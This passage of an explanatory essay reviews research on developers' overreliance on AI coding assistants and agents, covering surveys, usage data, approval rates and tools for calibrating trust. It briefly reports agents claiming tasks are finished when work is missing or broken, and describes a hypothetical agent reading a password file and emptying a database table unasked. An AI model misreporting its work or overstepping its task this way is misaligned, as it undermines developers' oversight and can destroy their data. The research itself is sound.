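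Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who could use AI, but not how they used it. So the developers who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable, and would have scored well anyway. The best result also comes from only two people.

The experiment shows that AI can stop developers from learning something new, which is different from eroding a skill they already have. It also covered about an hour of work, and the researchers asked participants to finish as fast as they could. One participant admitted to getting "lazy" with the assistant and reading the introduction to Trio less closely. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have gone back to the introduction.

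Research outside programming also suggests that it matters which part of the work people hand over. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which AI help that replaced people's own reasoning was associated with weaker short-term learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the long-term effect of delegating work as an open question. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Logs of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have.

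### Which kind of knowledge protects?

General programming experience didn't protect participants who used AI from learning less about Trio. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the sample "mostly junior". Only four had three years of experience or less, so the result shows little about beginners.

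Random assignment gave the two groups similar programming experience, but the group without AI had learned more about Trio and was better at finding faults in Trio code. This is the best evidence that knowing the particular library helps developers recognise wrong suggestions. It also fits the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, in which professional Java developers all left out the certificate check.

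The evidence is still indirect because a debugging question reveals that the code contains an error, while a suggestion in an editor gives no such hint. A better test would be to show both groups a mix of correct and incorrect Trio code and count how much of each they accept.

The evidence that experience protects against overreliance is weakest for knowledge of how the tool usually behaves. The students in Shah's study felt they could predict Copilot's behaviour, but this knowledge may go out of date whenever the model changes. Familiarity can also make people less watchful. Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands from an agent may barely read the next one.

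General programming skill is still necessary, because people who can't follow code have few ways to check it beyond seeing whether it runs. This skill also helps developers fill gaps in their knowledge of a library. A programmer who has never used NumPy can look up the default in `np.std` on its reference page in a minute, if something prompts them to look.

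## What changes when an agent writes the whole change?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The agent proposes 600 new lines across 12 files. While working, it also installed a package, opened a settings file that contains the database password, and emptied a table so that its tests could start with no old data. The developer can review the 600 lines, but they don't show that the agent read the password or emptied the table. If the table held real data, the agent deleted it before the developer had a chance to object.

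A developer working with an agent has to judge both its code and its actions. The code is much longer than an editor's suggestion, and she seldom has her own version in mind for comparison. The agent may ask her to approve each action separately, often while she is busy with something else, and she has to predict what the action will do.

### More code than anyone can read closely

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff (the lines that changed) and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the code. Only 38% relied on automated tests, and 21% on another developer.

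Of the respondents asked, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nor could they safely rely on the agent's own account, since 41% often saw agents report a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.

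Developers who can't read everything could give agents less freedom on riskier work, and to some extent they do. In testing, 53% gave agents a lot of autonomy, compared with 39% in security and compliance. But across 11 activities, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while average differences between activities explained only 2%. Each developer may still vary their approach from task to task in their own way, for instance by giving agents more freedom in areas they know well, and this could account for most of the remaining 70%.

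### Approving actions without a close look

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only about 100 people in each group, the survey can't rule out a sizeable difference either. It's safer to conclude that many careful code reviewers often approve some actions without close review than that the two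 habits are unrelated.

The 61% also includes developers who meet the threshold for only "at least one type" of action, such as someone who studies every command that deletes something but lets the agent open web pages freely. Wu and colleagues accept that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. A fifth of developers often let an agent read secrets without a close look, which is harder to excuse.

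Their explanation is that a diff shows something that already exists and that a reviewer can come back to, whereas a developer answering a permission request has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, usually in the middle of a task. In support, they note that developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check. Those developers may also just be more careful in general. Oddly, developers who checked code against documentation were more likely to let agents read secrets without close review, but that was one of only six significant results among 76 comparisons, so it deserves little weight.

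Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use probably doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suggest that these developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work, since 57% of all respondents said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. Careless approval could also explain why some developers knew of incidents, because they are likely to have more of their own to report.

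Respondents chose to take part in this survey, mostly after seeing it on LinkedIn or on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and developers who had given up on agents weren't included. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because many respondents had finished too quickly to be credible. The percentages therefore don't describe developers in general. Comparisons within the sample are somewhat safer, but people who tend to tick many boxes would report both more incidents and more loose approvals, even if the two were unrelated. The answers are also self-reported, and developers may not remember how closely they read a request they approved in two seconds.

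### Complacency or a better way to supervise?

Usage records don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
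| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving every step to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, so they have less need to interrupt. Part of the rise would therefore happen even if experienced users paid no more attention than new ones. The Decoder, a news site, concluded more sceptically that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people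 who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. Similarly, 65% of Wu's respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

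Developers also object when an agent shows them its plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to perform an action. The 97% approval rate for actions doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, someone who approves 97% is rejecting some harmless ones.

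To find out how many dangerous requests people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

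In the terms used earlier, that is an overreliance rate of 86%, far higher than the 51% in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The decline over the session is consistent with complacency, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they had less reason to read closely than a developer at work. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check has been the default on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans since August 2026. Even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve most of them.

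So the two explanations can both be right, because they concern different risks. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually goes wrong visibly over several minutes, so a developer who is watching can interrupt and correct it with little loss. Watching probably controls the direction of the work better than approving 50 commands one by one. But a command that deletes a database finishes before anyone can interrupt it, so a developer who switches to automatic approval and watches the output can't effectively check that kind of action herself.

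Among nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and many of those would be ordinary, such as emailing a customer. But at that rate, an average of one in every 125 actions is irreversible, and the developer has to notice it among the other 124.

Developers seem to recognise this when they describe what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In Wu's survey, 66% of the 175 answers included a request for more reliable work, but 59% included a request to see what the agent does and why, limit what it can touch, or undo its mistakes. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

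### What reviewers do with an agent's pull request

After an agent finishes, its code may go to a reviewer who didn't watch it work. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 of the AI-written ones. 65% of respondents rated their initial trust lower for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones.

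| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ways of checking complicated logic** | | |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the code | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Work through the code mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| **What most often counts as enough to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
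| **Usual response if a doubt remains** | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers reported using about three checks on average for both AI code and a colleague's code, but the checks differed. They could ask a colleague what a strange line was for, but with an agent's code they could ask only the person who had prompted it, who might not know. The share who would stop a review because nobody clearly owned the code rose from 15% for a colleague's code to 29% for an agent's.

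Reviewers run tests more often on AI code but are less willing to approve it on the basis of those tests. This is consistent, because the agent may have written the tests too, with the same mistaken assumption, so a pass is useful but doesn't justify approval on its own. Reviewers can rely on their own reasoning instead, but that makes sense only if they reason well, and a change across many files is much harder to follow than the short functions Kaufman and Murali used.

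The question described code that was "probably not wrong" but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. A reviewer who blocks all such changes will let fewer faults through but will also hold up a lot of correct code. Holding it up is underreliance if the team could have resolved the doubt with little effort.

These answers may exaggerate the contrast. The two versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first, so respondents could see that the researchers were looking for differences. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If the same holds for changes written by agents, the size and complexity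 of those changes may be a bigger problem than any bias about who wrote them.

GitHub records don't show reviewers giving agents' code more attention either. As mentioned earlier, about 30% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person. Figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* imply a similar share, 31%, for people's pull requests in the same projects. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. In the study's wider set of projects, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review at all.

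Companies may review more than open-source projects do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests, so a manual review can involve much less than reading every line.

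Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Many teams must use both kinds of review, since this group overlaps with the 82%. An agent's review can find real faults, but it has the same weakness as an assistant's explanation of its own code. About three quarters said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not faults the AI reviewer missed.

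CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overwhelmed. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said reviews had become slower since they adopted AI, compared with 25% who said faster. Wu's respondents, whom no vendor recruited, also said that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Only 22% of Kerner's respondents said their organisations count the defects that reach users, and without that count a company can't tell whether its reviews, human or automated, are working.

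### Vibe coding

Some developers respond to the amount of code by deciding not to read it. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this approach "vibe coding" in February 2025, and described accepting every change, no longer reading diffs, and pasting error messages back to the AI without comment. Unlike in the lapses described above, the developer chooses not to read the code before accepting it.

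People who say they are vibe coding often check more than that. For their study *Vibe Coding* (not the review of the same title cited earlier), Sarkar and Drosos searched YouTube and Twitch in March and April 2025 for programmers who recorded themselves vibe coding and talked as they worked. They analysed five videos in detail, covering about eight and a half hours of work by four developers. The developers worked on an animated diagram, new features for a gaming website, a program for asking questions about a code base, and a website to help students apply for jobs.

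All four developers scanned the code instead of reading each line. They judged a diff by its size and shape, then looked for familiar function names and for comments the AI had written. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds because he could tell they were what he wanted. He also rejected code that called nonexistent functions, and read error messages in the browser to work out what had gone wrong.

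They ran their programs constantly, and some also consulted documentation. The developer of the job website compared generated components with the documentation of the library they came from. He also gave the agent a link to another library's official pages and told it to use them. Sarkar and Drosos suggest that developers look at documentation partly to learn what the AI should produce, so they can judge later changes at a glance. Like programmers in acceleration mode, they then have something to compare the code with.

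A two-second scan works best for faults that change how the code looks, such as a missing section or the wrong function. It would almost certainly miss the flawed `range(0, 10)` in the chart example or the missing setting in `np.std(x)`. Small mismatches can also cause problems later. In another video that Sarkar and Drosos watched, a developer building a currency app wanted exchange rates for a range of dates but hadn't said so. The AI added a single-date picker, and he accepted it. When he later asked explicitly for a range elsewhere in the app, the new code still fetched only one date, and he blamed the earlier choice.

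Four developers can't represent everyone who vibe codes. All four could program, but Fawzy and colleagues found that some people without training never check the code. The four developers were also performing for an audience, which could have made them more careful or less. One decided not to test part of his program and said "let's just wing it". Another said she would review a change before releasing it, and a viewer objected that code review isn't vibe coding.

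Vibe coding is easiest to justify when little depends on the code and its faults are easy to see. The developer who made the animated diagram could judge it by looking at the arrows, and a mistake in the code would have harmed nobody. By the cost-benefit reasoning described earlier, reading that code line by line would have been a waste of time. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) likewise argues that a solo developer with no users faces a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. Some companies also release low-risk changes without human review. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out this way, but that engineers who release risky changes unreviewed lose that freedom until their record improves.

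Projects that start with low stakes don't always stay that way. The developer of the job website said it didn't need to be ready for real use, but he was already planning to charge for it, and it handled people's résumés. Once the site has customers, someone needs to go back and read the code he skimmed.

An agent's actions can also be much riskier than the code it writes. An agent that builds a throwaway game on a work laptop may be able to read the company's passwords or delete unrelated files. The developer using it can reasonably skip reading the game's code, but she still has good reason to limit what the agent can access.

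## Which tools and habits improve calibration?

Anything that makes developers more suspicious will reduce overreliance, but it may also make them reject good code. Suppose developer A accepted 14 of 20 wrong suggestions and 76 of 80 right ones, then started seeing a warning beside every suggestion and rejected half of what she would have accepted. Her overreliance would fall from 70% to 35%, but her underreliance would rise from 5% to 52.5%, and she would make 51 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 82. A remedy improves calibration only if it lowers overreliance without raising underreliance, so it has to help developers tell right code from wrong. Some of the best-known experiments can't show whether a remedy does this because they gave participants only faulty code.

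### Confidence scores

An assistant could show how likely each suggestion is to be right, so that developers know where to look harder. A model's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the suggestions it scores 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. If Y is 1 for a right suggestion and 0 for a wrong one, this means:

E[Y | score = p] = p

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and gives each one of two scores.

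| Raw score | Suggestions | Right | Share right | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.70 |

The raw scores are too high by 0.05 in the first row and 0.20 in the second, an average calibration error of 0.125. Rescaling reduces the error to zero and lets developers see that suggestions in the second row are wrong three times as often as those in the first.

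However, the assistant could also get zero error by showing 0.80 beside all 100 suggestions, which wouldn't help anyone decide which to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well the scores predict each outcome. They square the difference between each score and its outcome (1 or 0), then average the results. In this example, always showing 0.80 gives 0.160. The raw scores give 0.171, which is 7% worse, and the rescaled scores give 0.150, which is 6% better.

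A model writes code one token (a word, symbol or fragment) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Raw scores come from these probabilities. A common score for a whole suggestion is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405 and the score is its cube root, about 0.74.

A common way to rescale the scores is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past suggestions whose outcomes are known:

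rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × raw score + b))

In the example, a = 27 and b = −23.45 turn 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.90 into 0.70. As long as a is positive, the curve keeps suggestions in the same order as their raw scores. It can correct exaggerated scores, but it can't separate right suggestions from wrong ones if the raw scores don't already do so.

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 24.8 million code completions from Mellum, a small model made by the software company JetBrains. Developers on 759,983 devices had seen the completions in their code editors in the first half of 2025 and accepted 26% of them.

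| Scores | Average calibration error | Prediction of acceptance, compared with always guessing the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | 56% worse |
| Rescaled | 0.092 | 1.5% worse |
| Rescaled for each developer | 0.066 | 2% better |

Rescaling removed most of the exaggeration in the scores, but they still predicted developers' decisions slightly worse than always predicting 26%. Fitting the rescaling curve to each developer's history helped a little, but fitting it to each developer's work on a single project made the predictions worse than guessing when there was little data.

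These results concern whether developers accepted the code, not whether it was correct. According to Koohestani and colleagues, earlier studies found that confidence predicted whether code passes its tests better than it predicted acceptance here, so it may still help developers find faults. But a score fitted to each developer's acceptances would be a poor guide for someone who accepts 70% of the wrong suggestions, because it would rate those suggestions highly.

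The researchers worked with three designers, interviewed five developers and surveyed 153 to find out how developers want to see such a signal. In the survey, 51% preferred yellow highlighting on less reliable lines of generated code, 37% preferred a yellow marker beside completions, and 12% wanted neither. The typical rating for usefulness was 3 out of 5. Both designs used colour, so the survey can't support Koohestani and colleagues' conclusion that developers prefer colours to numbers. The evidence for that comes from the interviews, in which developers said that a score alone wouldn't help them decide and asked for reasons. The survey also used still pictures, so it doesn't show whether either design would change what developers accept.

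### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single score for a 20-line suggestion doesn't show which line to check. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways of highlighting individual tokens. They asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three pieces of code generated by OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and once with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

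A correct token can still be unlikely. For example, many names would work for a new variable, so each has a low probability. In one task, Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 wrongly added a "0" to the end of every answer. The highlights for unlikely tokens marked correct words such as `if` and `return`, while the highlights for likely edits marked only the "0".

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
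|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were about 10% faster when tokens likely to be edited were highlighted than when unlikely tokens were highlighted. The advantage over no highlights was less certain, and the differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance. Participants also changed more of the tokens likely to be edited when these were highlighted, leaving 35% of them alone rather than 54%.

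Vasconcelos and colleagues made the likely-edit highlights by having six other programmers correct each of the same three pieces of code, then marking whatever at least four of them had changed. The highlights therefore came close to showing where the code needed correcting. The experiment shows that good highlights can help, but not that a tool can produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general model on records of how programmers edit suggestions.

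All three pieces of code contained errors, so the experiment couldn't measure whether highlights lead people to reject entirely correct code. As indirect evidence, though, misplaced highlights caused little extra editing. Many of the unlikely tokens were correct, and participants kept 74% of them when they were highlighted and 77% when they weren't. One participant reported ignoring the highlights because there were so many. That avoids needless changes, but someone who gets used to ignoring highlights may also ignore a useful one.

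Good highlights could also make developers less careful with unmarked code. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass every test provided, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of nine people with likely-edit highlights missed this failure, compared with three of ten with unlikely-token highlights and two of eleven with none. The three with likely-edit highlights submitted their code sooner than the others who missed it, but the groups were too small to show that the highlights were responsible.

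Koohestani and colleagues describe HiLDe, a 2025 tool by González and colleagues that shows where the model is uncertain and offers other ways to continue the code at those points. They report that the tool reduced security vulnerabilities and gave developers more control.

### Showing values while the code runs

Highlights depend on a model to predict where the faults are. Another approach makes it easier for developers to check the code themselves. For *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that displays the value of each variable beside every line and updates it as the code changes. Eight participants used this display, while nine used the same editor without it and had to press a button to run the code. Fifteen of the 17 were students.

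One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. All five AI suggestions were wrong. Some found the most common pair but handled ties incorrectly, and the example string contained a tie. The final answer looked reasonable, but the intermediate values showed two pairs with the same count. Five of the eight people who had the display of intermediate values noticed the problem this way, compared with one person without it.

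Three people without the display submitted faulty code for this task, believing it was right. One never ran it. Another relied partly on the AI's comments, one of which said that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In a second task, which used the data library pandas, two of the five suggestions were correct, but three people without the display ran out of time before choosing one. The researchers count this as underreliance, although running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting correct code.

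Nobody who saw the display of live values made either kind of error, as you would expect if the display helped. But with groups this small, a difference like this would arise by chance about 21% of the time in each task, so the paper's conclusion that live values reduce both kinds of error is too strong. The display made the pandas task feel clearly easier, but not the letter task.

The editor can show live values only if the program is complete and has an input to run on. The values reveal a fault only if that input triggers it and the developer recognises the result as wrong. For example, a display beside `np.std(x)` would show a plausible number, which wouldn't reveal the wrong default.

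### Asking the developer to confirm examples

TiCoder, a research tool, asks developers questions before it shows them any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, designed it for requests that have more than one reasonable interpretation. Suppose a developer wants a function that recognises two lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder generates several versions of the function and several tests, runs every test on every version, and asks the developer something like this:

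`text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb_cc") == True?`

If the developer answers no, TiCoder discards every version that accepts three words. It chooses the question by counting how many versions pass each test and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With eight versions, a test that four pass and four fail scores 1, and either answer eliminates four. A test that seven pass and one fails scores 1/7, and the answer may eliminate only one. Three even splits reduce eight versions to one.

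The researchers tested TiCoder with 15 people, nine of them from academia. Each task had five AI suggestions, one right and four wrong, and participants had to decide which, if any, was right. They judged correctly 40% of the time with an ordinary assistant and 84% with a version of TiCoder that asked them to confirm or reject tests. The figure was 64% with a version that asked them to supply the correct outputs, which wasn't clearly better than the ordinary assistant.

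TiCoder usually left three or four suggestions to choose from, which made guessing easier, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 40% to 84%. In at least five of the mistakes with the ordinary assistant, participants chose faulty code, so the gain probably reflects less overreliance. Fakhoury and colleagues don't report underreliance separately.

A wrong answer to one of TiCoder's questions eliminates all the correct code. One function had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a list. Every participant who was shown a test with 0 as the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the answer gave 3. In a simulation where the user never made a mistake, TiCoder raised the share of correct code by about 46 percentage points within five questions. A user with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would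 get all five right only 59% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) broadens TiCoder's approach into a proposal that developers state what they want precisely enough for a computer to check it. It cites the 2024 experiment as evidence, but describes all 15 participants as professional developers.

The approach assumes that people can judge a test that AI wrote. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues examined a related assumption in 2026 and found that programmers recognised only 49% of wrong assertions. However, those assertions stated general rules, while TiCoder's users judge a single example at a time. Only 10% of participants recognised the error in an assertion about finding the values that two lists share, which failed when a list contained repeated values. *Intent Formalization* uses the same task,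 and its example user settles how to treat repeated values by rejecting one test. Noticing that `[1, 1]` is the wrong answer is probably easier than noticing that a formula produces it, but neither experiment compared the two.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues also found that plain-language explanations didn't help people judge assertions overall. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with an inaccurate explanation than with an accurate one. People were also more confident with a poor explanation (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). An assistant that explains every suggestion may therefore make developers feel more certain without helping them spot faults.

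### Warnings, conflicting answers and delays

Developers often need explicit instructions before they implement security measures, according to past research described in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026). The password experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues tested three ways of prompting developers whose assistant gave insecure advice: security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions, and official guidelines on storing passwords.

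*From Preventive to Reactive* cites this experiment twice, attributing the reduction in insecure code to the prompts and guidelines in one passage and to the prompts and warnings in the other. Only the prompts appear in both accounts, so the evidence for the guidelines and the warnings is less clear. Because the assistant's advice was deliberately insecure, the experiment also couldn't show whether warnings would make developers reject good advice.

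A warning's design probably matters too. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub*, which wasn't about AI-generated code, found that all of GitHub's measures to alert developers to security problems improved security, but by very different amounts. A warning beside every suggestion doesn't help developers tell which ones are wrong, whereas a warning that appears only beside MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords, shows them exactly what to change.

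Another idea is to show several AI answers that disagree. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with general information, not code. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that seeing inconsistent answers reduced overreliance and improved understanding. But Lee and colleagues measured how capable people thought the AI was and how well they understood the information, so their results don't show how often developers would accept wrong code.

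Everyone in the live programming experiment could see five suggestions at once, but this alone wasn't enough to make the differences clear. One participant without the live display said they were "all almost the same thing". Two people tested only one suggestion, so they never saw that other suggestions gave a different answer. Conflicting suggestions seem most useful when a tool runs them all and shows an input on which their results differ, as TiCoder does.

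Tools can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Wang and colleagues cite research in which delaying the answer encouraged people to analyse it and made them less likely to trust it too much. They point out that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that classify or predict, so the result may not hold for code. A developer who has to write a first attempt would have something to compare the suggestion with, but would lose much of the time the assistant saves. She might also reject a correct solution because it differs from her own. Writing down the expected result for one or two inputs takes less time and has a similar benefit.

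### Do links to documentation help?

Most developers say they want AI answers to cite sources. A link lets them compare the code with the official page, but developers who don't open it may trust the code more just because the link is there.

Koohestani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues on how people rely on language models. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which raises acceptance without improving judgement. Providing sources reduced overreliance, but Koohestani and colleagues don't mention whether people opened the sources or whether the study involved code.

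An experiment could test whether documentation links mainly inform people or mainly reassure them. Half the participants would get a link to the correct documentation with every suggestion, right or wrong, and the researchers would record who opened it. If links mainly inform people, this group should accept fewer wrong suggestions than the other, and the improvement should come from suggestions whose links they opened. If links mainly reassure people, this group should accept more wrong suggestions, especially when they don't open the links.

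### A procedure for checking a suggestion

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends checking each kind of fault with the simplest method that can detect it. The steps below combine that advice with the results above, starting with the checks that take the least effort. The note after each step shows whether researchers have tested it or only advised it.

1. Before asking for code, write down two or three inputs and their correct outputs, including an unusual case. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) recommends giving these to the assistant with the request. It also recommends asking the AI for edge cases, but the developer should work out the expected results from the requirements or a trusted source. *Only advised.*
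2. If the code handles passwords, logins, payments or personal data, make security an explicit requirement of the task. *Tested for password storage, where security prompts reduced insecure code.*
3. Run the code on a small input and look at the intermediate values as well as the final result. If a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, stop here. *Tested with 17 people, with promising but inconclusive results. The rule for when to stop is only advised.*
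4. If the request could mean more than one thing, ask for several versions and find an input on which they disagree. Decide which result is right, and leave the question open if you aren't sure. *Tested with 15 people using TiCoder, with a clear improvement. Doing it by hand is only advised.*
5. Look up every unfamiliar function or package in the official documentation for the installed version, and compare the default settings with what the task needs. *Only advised.*
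6. If a hidden fault could do serious harm, add a check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a test with malicious input or a review by a colleague who knows the risk. *Only advised.*
7. When an agent does the work, limit what it can reach and run tests that it can't change. Jarmak describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, so an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence. *Only advised, except that Anthropic found an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.*

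Not every suggestion needs all of these steps. A developer who wants a rough idea of the spread of a thousand sensor readings can run `np.std(x)` and stop at step 3, because the wrong default hardly matters with that much data. If she is publishing a result based on three readings, the default matters a lot, so she should go on to step 5 and look it up.
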